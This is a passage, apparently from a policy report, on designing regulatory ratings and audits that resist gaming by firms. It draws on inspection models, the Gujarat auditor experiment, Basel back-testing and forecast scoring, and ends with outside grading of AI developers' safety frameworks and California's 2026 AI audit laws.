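D and A are what an extra unit of documentation and an extra unit of accuracy are worth to the regulator, r is how strongly the firm dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the assessor's errors in measuring documentation. The formula applies when the firm does some of both kinds of work and has its own reasons for caring about accuracy. If D is 0.9, A is 1 and the assessor makes no errors, the best reward is 0.4, less than half of what the documentation is worth. If rσ² is 1 instead, the best reward drops to about 0.23. If documentation is worth less than half as much as accuracy, the formula gives a negative number, and since firms can easily write less, the regulator should offer no reward.

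All this assumes that documentation hinders accuracy work. It may help instead, for example if writing down a test procedure leads staff to follow it properly. The last term in the cost then becomes −ag/2, and the same new rating raises accuracy work from about 0.53 to 1.2. The ISO 14001-certified factories may have included some where documentation helped and others where it hindered, which would fit their uneven results.

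Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best reward for visible work can be zero even when an assessor can measure that work. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. If a builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed will draw all of that attention away from care. A fixed price is then better, provided the builder will do some careful work without extra pay. Similarly, a regulator might do better to require assurance from every firm and attach no reward to the grade. But a large company can hire separate people to write its documents, so documentation and the assurance work itself may compete less for attention than speed and care do for one builder.

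### When inspections depend on a firm's record

Firms often obey pollution rules even though inspectors seldom visit and fines are small. Harrington (1988) proposed an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006) described and tested in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The regulator divides firms into a light group, which it seldom inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. If it catches a firm violating in the light group, it moves the firm to the strict group, where the firm gets a chance to move back if the regulator finds it complying. This is close to a rating that rewards a good record with less scrutiny.

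Suppose complying costs a firm 4 per period. The regulator inspects 10% of the light group per period and imposes no fines there. It inspects 30% of the strict group, fines violators 10, and moves every firm it finds in compliance back to the light group. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so a cost of 1 next period counts as 0.95 today.

The firm's best policy turns out to be to violate in the light group and comply in the strict one. Let L be the total cost it expects from now on if it is in the light group, and S the total if it is in the strict group. Under this policy,

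L = 0.95 × (0.9L + 0.1S)

S = 4 + 0.95 × (0.3L + 0.7S).

The solution is roughly L = 17.7 and S = 27.0, so being in the strict group costs the firm 9.3 more. Violating there saves the firm 4 but carries an expected fine of 3, so complying costs 1 more in the short run. But complying also gives the firm a 30% chance of moving to the light group, which is worth 0.95 × 0.3 × 9.3, or about 2.7. In the light group, violating saves the firm 4 and carries a 10% risk of being moved to the strict group, which costs it only about 0.9.

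Each period, 10% of the firms in the light group move to the strict group, and 30% of those in the strict group move back. The group sizes hold steady when the light group is three times as large, so a firm spends a quarter of its time in the strict group. The average inspection rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would be 1.5, and no firm would pay 4 to avoid it. Sorting firms into two groups raises compliance from zero to 25% with the same number of inspections.

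The scheme helps overall, but at any moment every firm in the better-rated group is violating and every firm in the worse-rated group is complying. The "good guys", as Cason and Gangadharan call them, can risk cheating. A customer who chose a firm by its good grade would always pick a violator, and so would a regulator that used the grade to decide whose products needed less review. The prospect of a better grade gives firms in the worse-rated group a reason to comply, but a good grade shows only that the regulator has not caught the firm recently.

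Comparing Harrington's scheme with uniform inspection also overstates its advantage. The regulator could instead pick a quarter of the firms once, inspect them slightly more than 40% of the time, and never inspect the rest. The chosen firms would comply, and inspections would average about 10%. Harrington's scheme can achieve the same compliance with fewer inspections, but not with the numbers in the example. Inspecting 16% of the strict group and 5.3% of the light group would also give 25% compliance, with inspections averaging 8%.

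Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer inspections, in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the light group. In the original example, if the regulator moved 10% of the light group each period by lottery, firms would face the same risk of transfer and so behave the same way, but the average inspection rate would be 7.5% instead of 15%. The grade would then contain no information about how firms in the light group had behaved. Friesen also points out that sorting firms has no advantage if the regulator wants all of them to comply all the time. Firms in the light group would comply only if the expected fine there exceeded the cost of complying, and achieving that would take as many inspections as having no groups.

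Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply or violate over a series of periods and earned real money. In one version, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was only 150, but a student found complying there had a 90% chance of moving back to the light group. The model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the strict group, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. Students generally responded to the incentives in the expected direction, but less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the gap by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the more profitable option.

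There is less evidence from real firms. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's research on American paper mills, which found that regulators inspected a mill more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. That fits the scheme, but firms might obey lenient regulators for another reason. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, proposes that an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

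### Why data that firms can game should count for less

Even if nobody changes how a firm behaves, a regulator still has to decide how far to trust the evidence behind its grade. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, considered a decision-maker who judges people by data they can manipulate, such as a search engine that ranks websites by their text. In a rating, the evidence *x* might be a score for documentation, and η (eta) the true quality of the firm's assurance. The regulator gives a grade of

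Y = βx + β₀,

where β (beta) is the weight it puts on the evidence and β₀ is a constant that it adds to every grade. Firms respond by inflating the evidence, so that

x = η + mβγ.

Here γ (gamma) is a firm's ability or willingness to game, and m is larger when the evidence is easier to manipulate or the grade matters more to firms. If the regulator gives the evidence no weight (β = 0), firms have no reason to game and the evidence equals the true quality. As β rises, firms inflate the evidence more.

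The regulator tries to match each firm's grade, Y, to its quality, η, by minimising the average of (Y − η)². If all firms gamed equally, it could subtract the same amount from every score without making the grades less accurate. But firms differ in their talent for gaming, γ, so a high score may come from that talent or from good assurance.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the regulator chooses the best constant, the average error is

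(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part is the error from underweighting real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming that affects the grade. The table compares four weights. Its last column shows the weight a statistician would recommend after studying the evidence firms produced under the weight in the first column.

| Weight (β) | How the regulator might choose it | Average error | Weight the new data suggest |
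|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Use the correlation from before the rating | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | Keep re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | Commit in advance to the best weight | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Before the rating was introduced, evidence and quality rose together one for one, so a regulator using past data would estimate a weight of 1. Using that weight would set off so much gaming that the ratings would be no more useful than giving every firm the same grade. If the regulator then re-estimated the weight from new data, it would get 0.5. At that lower weight, firms would game less, and the next estimate would be 0.8. The one after that would be 0.61, and the weight would eventually settle at 0.68.

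The best weight is lower still, at 0.59. At 0.68, the regulator already makes the best use of the evidence it gets, so a small cut does little harm, and it also reduces gaming, which makes the evidence more reliable. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 adds about 0.03 to the error because the regulator underuses the evidence, and removes about 0.06 because the evidence is better. In this example, most of the total improvement comes from abandoning the old correlation, and commitment adds a modest further gain.

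The best weight to give evidence falls towards zero as the grade becomes more valuable to firms or the evidence becomes easier to manipulate. The same documents should therefore count for less in a rating that lets a firm skip product reviews than in one that only lets it choose some of its own checks.

The rule of giving data less weight than past correlations suggest has an exception. If firms with poor assurance game more than firms with good assurance, gaming narrows the visible gap between them. If gaming is also mild, the best weight can be above 1, because the regulator has to widen the gap again. Even then, the best weight is below any positive weight at which re-estimation would settle.

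A more serious limit for a regulator is that Frankel and Kartik treat all effort to raise the score as useless. Firms often respond to a rating by both gaming it and improving, and a lower weight discourages both. The advice can also reverse if the regulator cares enough about γ itself. A firm that can quickly produce whatever an assessor asks for may be well organised, which may be part of what the regulator wants to know.

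### When the assumptions fail

Friesen assumes the regulator knows how much it costs a firm to comply, which it often won't. Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs.

Suppose the original inspection scheme applies to a mixed industry of 300 firms, where complying costs nothing for 100 firms, 4 for another 100 and 12 for the rest. Firms with no costs always comply and stay in the light group. Firms with costs of 4 violate in the light group and comply in the strict group. Firms with costs of 12 never comply, because the chance of returning to the light group makes complying worthwhile only up to a cost of about 8.9, so they stay in the strict group once the regulator has caught them. The light group ends up with 100 compliant firms and 75 violators, and the strict group with 25 compliant firms and 100 violators.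 The better grade is now a reasonable guide, since 57% of firms in the light group comply, compared with 20% in the strict group.

The regulator can tell which situation it is in from its inspections of the light group. If all firms had costs of 4, every inspection there would find a violation, while in the mixed industry about 43% would. If the regulator adopted Friesen's version to save money, it would stop inspecting the light group and lose this information.

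The models also assume that firms know exactly what earns a good grade. Suppose instead that the regulator changes its criteria from year to year, so documentation has a 50% chance of counting. In the first example, a firm that doesn't mind risk would treat the reward for documentation as 0.5 instead of 1, and accuracy work would recover from 0 to 0.2. But if the reward for accuracy is just as uncertain, it is also halved, to 0.2, and the firm again does no accuracy work. Under Ofwat's framework, for instance, the uncertainty about grades applied to real improvements as well as to better presentation.

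Professional pride makes less difference than one might hope. Even if the 0.4 reward for accuracy in the first example were the satisfaction staff get from doing the job properly, a reward of 1 for documentation would still outweigh it. Pride worth 0.8 a unit would keep accuracy work at 0.4. In the inspection scheme, pride reduces the effective burden of complying, so a firm with enough of it behaves like the firms in the mixed industry that always comply.

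Pride can even make a grade less informative if only some firms have it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a scrupulous firm has a low γ. If every firm is equally unscrupulous, the regulator can correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from each score. But when only half the firms game, that subtraction gives the honest half worse grades than they deserve, which may be how Bevan and Hood's "saints" learn to game.

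Finally, the regulator has to keep its word even when it is tempted not to. In the original inspection example, firms in the strict group would stop complying if the regulator cut inspections there from 30% to below about 18%. Cutting them would look like an easy way to save money, because inspectors never find a violation in that group. The regulator would also have to defend imposing no fines in the light group, where every inspection finds a violation. Fines there would narrow the difference between the groups, giving firms in the strict group less reason to want to leave.

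A regulator that gives documents a weight of 0.59 will be similarly tempted to raise it after firms have submitted their evidence. It will estimate a weight of 0.74 from its own data, and raising the weight would make that year's grades more accurate. Firms would then expect it to do the same next time and game more, and the weight would drift back to 0.68. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can have the same effect, because a bank that made too little use of credit data would lose out to its rivals. Private assessors competing to give accurate grades could have the same difficulty. A regulator with sole charge of the grades doesn't face this competition, but if it grades by overall judgement, as Ofwat did, firms can't check whether it has kept to the weight it promised.

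## Which design features resist gaming?

A regulator can reduce gaming by giving a firm's documents less weight, but it then has less information to base its rating on. It can instead look for evidence that is harder for firms to game, or reduce what firms gain from gaming their grade. The best evidence on any of these methods comes from a randomised experiment on who chooses and pays the assessor.

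### Taking the assessor away from the firm

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

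Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants by lottery. For two years they randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors from a central fund, with a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, the worst quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

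The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants that still chose their own auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, these auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass and close enough to the limit to avoid attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

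The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly at the plants with the new arrangement, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, because 39% of the particle readings at those plants were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The new arrangement reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, measured about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times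 the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

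The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors given only higher pay would simply keep the extra money, and auditors subject only to repeat checks would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants could still choose whom to hire. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call those figures far from definitive.

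Over a longer period, auditors in such a scheme might start colluding with the people who repeat their readings. Plants can also avoid a strict auditor by submitting no audit, as about 30% of plants in both groups did in the first year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the comparison group were doing this.

An assurance rating would be harder to protect in this way than a pollution reading. A second engineer can sample the same chimney, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a company's internal audits are any good. Repeat assessments would at least show how often they disagree, which Ofwat's ratings never did. Random assignment also costs more where an assessor needs months to understand a firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in such cases.

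India has since adopted part of this design nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, call for random assignment of auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. Those guidelines matter because random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a real audit. The rules also allow an auditor to audit a project at its owner's request. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

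### Comparing claims with what happened

Back-testing checks a firm's claims against later events, so the quality of its paperwork doesn't affect the result. The most developed example comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Some banks use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses, which gives them a reason to understate their risks. Each day the model produces a *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should average 2.5 of them in a year of 250 trading days.

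Supervisors multiply the capital figure from the bank's model by a number that depends on how many exceptions the model had. The table gives the multipliers in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* as it stood in August 2026.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 1.88 |
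| | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Going from green to red raises the multiplier by a third, and the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using its model. Banks must also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital by the regulator's standard formula.

The Basel Committee uses three zones because luck has a large effect on the number of exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's stated value. *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives an accurate model a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. A model that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. No single pass mark would clear nearly all the good models and catch nearly all the bad ones. The amber zone lets a supervisor ask for more information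 before concluding that a model is wrong.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013 and found that they under-reported their risks despite this test. An accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But after a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Lower equity alone should not cause this, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk. Using some simplifying assumptions, the paper estimates that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20%.

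The timing of the penalty helps explain why banks would do this. A bank short of equity saves capital immediately by reporting less risk. Any penalty comes months later, when raising capital may be cheaper, and none may come if markets stay calm. The link between low equity and exceptions was several times stronger in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, so banks' reports were least reliable during the crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

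A more innocent explanation is that the banks worst prepared for the crisis lost equity and had failing models at the same time. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which addresses much but not all of this problem. They also looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks with no more than three exceptions in the past three quarters, which could expect to stay in the green zone, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. Those with four to eight, which could expect to be in the yellow zone anyway, averaged 2.38. They attribute the gap to incentives, since a bank already facing extra scrutiny has less to lose from another exception. But the yellow group had only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceptions may have a worse model.

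Evidence from lending supports the incentive explanation. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks in the same loan syndicates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. A market-wide shock can't easily explain this difference, because the banks were lending to the same borrowers. But *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) notes that only a few studies have examined the trade-off between saving capital now and paying a penalty later.

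Back-testing works best when outcomes come quickly and often. A bank gets 250 outcomes a year to test its forecasts against, far more than a chemical plant gets for its estimates of rare accidents.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A test that counts only exceptions also lets a firm pass by exaggerating its risks. From 2002 to 2006 the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far fewer than accurate models would have produced. A bank that exaggerates its risks must hold extra capital, but an assurance rating might carry no such penalty, and a firm could earn a clean record with claims too cautious to be useful.

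A regulator could instead ask a firm how likely each of its claims is to be wrong, and score the answers so that honest forecasts do best on average. Squared-error scoring, also called the Brier score, does this. An independent reviewer checks a claim and records 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The firm's score is the squared difference between that number and its forecast, and lower is better.

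Suppose the true chance of an error is 10%. If the firm reports 10%, its average score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.0900.

If it reports 2%, its average score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.02)² = 0.0964.

Reporting 30% would give 0.1300, so exaggerating also worsens the firm's expected score. In general, a false forecast raises that score by the square of its distance from the truth, so understating the chance by eight percentage points adds only 0.0064, the square of 0.08.

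Luck can easily hide a gap this small. Nine times out of ten the claim is right, and the firm that reported 2% scores slightly better than it would have by being honest. It scores worse only when the claim is wrong. Over a series of forecasts, reporting 2% gives a better score than honesty whenever fewer than 6% of the claims turn out wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens about 35% of the time with 10 forecasts and about 6% with 100. The average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 225 forecasts.

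Higher charges can make honesty pay on average with fewer forecasts, but they expose honest firms to large losses. Suppose a firm would gain $100,000 by reporting 2%. With a single forecast, the regulator would have to charge more than $15.6 million per point of score to outweigh that gain, and an honest firm whose claim turned out wrong would owe about $12.7 million. If the same gain depended on 100 forecasts, the charge could be a hundredth as large, and an honest firm would owe about $127,000 for each wrong claim.

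Firms could forecast only claims they are sure of, or search less hard for errors. The regulator would need to choose the claims and have someone other than the firm look for the errors. It should also square each forecast's error before averaging. Gujarat's bonus formula averaged the differences between readings without squaring them, so an auditor could offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another.

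### Surprise visits and changing indicators

Southern Water's staff could stop the flow at a treatment works because they knew when the sampler was coming. Unannounced sampling prevents this, though staff may still take more care once a visit begins. In Gujarat, plants knew their audit dates even under the new arrangement, and could have run their pollution controls only on those days. But they did not know when someone would come to repeat the readings.

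A regulator can keep secret when it will check firms and still publish its criteria, which meets firms' fair claim to know how they will be judged. Auditors in Gujarat knew that they faced a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, what it would test and how, but not which readings it would cover.

A surprise visit achieves little if a firm gains by preventing the sample from being taken. Southern's missed samples counted as passes. The Basel test instead counts a day with missing figures as an exception, which gives the bank a good reason to keep its records complete. If a gap may be innocent, a regulator could send the sampler back soon afterwards, again without notice. Surprise visits also waste some of the assessor's time, since the right manager may be away or the process may not be running.

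Changing which indicators are graded makes it harder for a firm to put all its effort into the ones that count. If a regulator has 20 indicators but always grades the same five, a firm gets no credit for work on the other 15. Drawing the five by lottery at the end of each year gives work on all 20 a chance of counting. The lottery makes grades noisier and harder to compare between years, though grading a few important indicators every year could reduce this problem. It also doesn't protect work that is missing from the list, such as the follow-up appointments that the English eye clinic delayed.

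Changing indicators are harder to reconcile with fairness, because a firm could lose a valuable grade over something it reasonably thought unimportant. Regulators can largely solve this by drawing the indicators at random from a published list, with a published standard for each. Secret criteria, or criteria that officials make up as they go, don't solve it and also discourage real improvement.

Publishing assessment models can be better than keeping them secret, even when firms may game the assessment. Zhao (2023) analysed a regulator's choice of whether to publish the models it uses to assess banks. Publication helps banks understand how their assets would perform in different economic conditions, but it also encourages banks with socially undesirable assets to manipulate their reports. In Zhao's analysis, the regulator does best to publish the models when its rule for passing banks is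 more likely to invite manipulation, and to keep them secret otherwise. This is a theoretical result about stress tests, and it depends on the regulator choosing its pass rule and disclosure policy together.

### Limiting what a grade can do

The features so far all improve the evidence. A regulator can also make a top grade less valuable, which reduces gaming in Frankel and Kartik's model. But a smaller reward also gives firms less reason to improve, and some may not bother to apply.

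How a reward or penalty changes with performance matters as well as its size. The Basel multiplier rises by 0.20 at the fifth exception, by 0.04 to 0.08 at each one after that, and not at all after the tenth, so a bank has a much stronger reason to avoid its fifth exception than its sixth. Smaller increases at the thresholds, and penalties that keep growing beyond them, would leave fewer firms with little reason to avoid further failures.

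Baseline requirements stop a firm from dropping its checks once it has the top grade. A bank in the green zone, for instance, still has to back-test every day and explain each exception in writing. The regulator also needs to keep doing some of its own inspections of top-rated firms, since those are the firms that violate in Harrington's scheme. These inspections cost money even when they find nothing wrong.

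Downgrading a firm quickly limits how long it can profit from a false grade. Suppose an undeserved grade is worth $10,000 a month, and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the problem at its next review. If reviews happen once a year, the penalty must exceed $240,000 to outweigh the gain. If they happen every three months, it only needs to exceed $60,000. The Basel Committee requires banks to run their desk-level tests every quarter and update which desks may use the bank's models.

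But a regulator that acts faster has less evidence and will downgrade more firms that were merely unlucky. It can reduce the harm by increasing scrutiny at the first warning and waiting for more evidence before changing the formal grade. Under the guidelines that Begley and colleagues quote, the burden was on a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model was sound.

Finally, a regulator should not lower a firm's grade for faults that the firm finds and reports itself. Begley and colleagues summarise a 1994 model by Kaplow and Shavell in which offenders confess because they prefer a certain, smaller penalty to the risk of a larger one. If a hidden fault has a 20% chance of being discovered and would then cost $100,000, hiding it costs $20,000 on average, so a firm would rather report it and pay $15,000. But Begley and colleagues point out that such models leave out firms that are much shorter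 of money now than they will be later. Such a firm may prefer to hide the fault and risk the larger penalty, which is a reason to keep the penalty for promptly reported faults very small. Toffel and Short's results suggest that this leniency is safest for firms with clean records.

Leniency reduces the penalty for reporting a fault but doesn't give a firm a reason to search for faults. The regulator could test how well a firm searches by planting some, as the drug company's quality manager did with understrength samples. If a firm finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its checks catch about 80% of them. If it also reports 24 genuine faults, there are probably about 30 in total. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical argument for contracts in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planted faults should go in test records or samples, not in a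 working aircraft. They also have to resemble real ones, and firms may still learn to recognise them.

The table matches each feature to the gaming it resists. Misreporting appears separately because some features work mainly against false statements.

| Feature | What it resists | Best evidence | How firms may adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns and pays assessors, and repeats some of their work | Misreporting; procedures that stay on paper, if assessors check that staff use them | Randomised experiment by Duflo and colleagues | Collude with assessors, or avoid the audit |
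| Back-testing | Procedures that stay on paper; effort moved to documents | Basel test, with the failures Begley and colleagues found | Understate risk now and accept a later penalty |
| Squared-error scoring of forecasts | Overconfident or overcautious claims | Arithmetic | Forecast only easy claims |
| Unannounced sampling | Care that lasts as long as the visit | Repeat checks in Gujarat; Southern Water's use of advance notice | Make samples impossible to take |
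| Indicators drawn by lottery | Effort moved to whatever counts | Reasoning about incentives | Neglect work that is not on the list |
| Smaller rewards for a top grade | All four kinds of gaming | Frankel and Kartik's model | Do less real improvement too |
| Baseline requirements and continued inspection | Dropping checks after earning the grade | Harrington's model | Do the minimum |
| Fast downgrades | Misreporting for short-term gain | Delayed penalties in Begley and colleagues | Dispute the evidence to gain time |
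| No lower grade for self-reported faults | Finding fewer faults | Toffel and Short's study of self-policing | Report trivial faults |
| Planted faults | Finding fewer faults | Rahman's theory; one drug company's practice | Learn to spot the planted ones |

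## Who judges AI developers' safety processes today?

Random assignment, repeat checks and planted faults need somebody with the authority to impose them. Until recently, nobody had that authority over AI developers in the US. Outside groups were the first to try to judge how these companies manage risk, working mainly from what the companies chose to publish.

Assessments of a developer's safety processes usually start with its *safety framework*, a published account of how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, did so in 2024. A typical framework lists the disasters the company worries about, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. It also describes the tests that would reveal this ability, the safeguards the company would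 add, and how it will hold itself to the plan. Each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk because there is no universal standard.

### Grades from outside groups

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for grading these frameworks, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
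| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
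| | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

The effectiveness criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and the adherence criteria concern whether the company will follow it. The last two criteria concern whether outsiders can confirm either. A rating of assurance in this report's wider sense would also use some of the other indicators, especially monitoring, oversight and stress testing.

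Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion and any further improvement would be marginal. A C means it satisfies the core of the criterion but leaves notable room for improvement, and an F means almost every part needs work. The definitions also refer to whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes. This is a weakness because companies want higher grades, and a long, polished document is an easy way to look diligent.

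The credibility criterion is harder to satisfy with good presentation. It depends on whether the evidence supports the company's choices, and following current best practice isn't enough. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) until somebody can formally verify that it is safe. The feasibility criterion favors weaker commitments, because a company can keep them more easily. Grading the two criteria separately shows this trade-off, which a single overall score would hide.

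The rubric's results would depend on who applied it. In a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, each person would grade the frameworks alone. In a Delphi study, the experts would see one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades, though some might defer to the most prominent participant. In an audit, graders would also see confidential documents and speak to staff. Only the audit gives them much chance of judging criteria such as empowerment, because a framework may promise that the safety team can overrule the product team without showing whether it ever has.

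Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of the rubric. Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, so scores may be inconsistent, and because grading requires judgement, only a limited number of people could do it credibly. The list of criteria is probably incomplete, the six grades may be hard to tell apart, and all the criteria count equally although some surely matter more. The rubric has no sample commitments, so a company graded D might not know what to change. Surveying graders would at least show how much they disagree.

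Later grades have covered companies as well as documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give developers letter grades based on public information and companies' answers to an optional questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores companies' risk management as a percentage, and its top score in 2025 was 35%. That year, Google DeepMind objected that such reports left out much of its safety work.

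That objection is reasonable, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that does little from one that does a lot but publishes little. The company can respond by publishing more, which may raise its grade even if its practices stay the same. Some of that rise would be deserved, since disclosure lets other people find mistakes. But a low grade from a nonprofit causes a developer only some embarrassment, and the nonprofit can't demand the evidence that would show what the developer actually does.

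### California regulates the auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state imposed this duty before it made rules for the people who check the frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that a company doesn't need an agency's approval for the rules it writes.

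Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Both use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, an audit of whether it does so should count. Such an audit examines the developer's assurance more than the model, so an auditor could find that every control works even if the model is dangerous in a way the framework doesn't mention.

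Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must avoid financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not accept a job with a company while working on its audit. An earlier draft would have extended this job ban for 12 months after the audit, so the final law leaves more room for an auditor to please a future employer.

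A law firm's summary on Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. Their reports must describe any deficiencies, how to fix them, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the limits of the audit. Such a report is much more useful to readers than a pass mark, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it to the audited company. Auditors keep copies for at least ten years.

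SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry. An auditor can apply to California's Government Operations Agency to become an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), which the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider applicants' technical staff, methods and independence, and to set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor security.

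Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, funding and governance. The reports don't have to cover how individual developers did, so California may learn little about what the IVOs found. The state does not grade anyone, and SB 813 expressly disclaims any recommendation or endorsement of an AI system. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

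### What an audit is worth in court

A developer's main legal reason to volunteer for an audit is that it could help in a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, that an audit "has been performed" to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Taken literally, this wording gives weight to having had an audit, whatever the result. But a court would probably want to know what the auditor found, and a victim's lawyers could point to any weakness that the auditor reported and the developer ignored.

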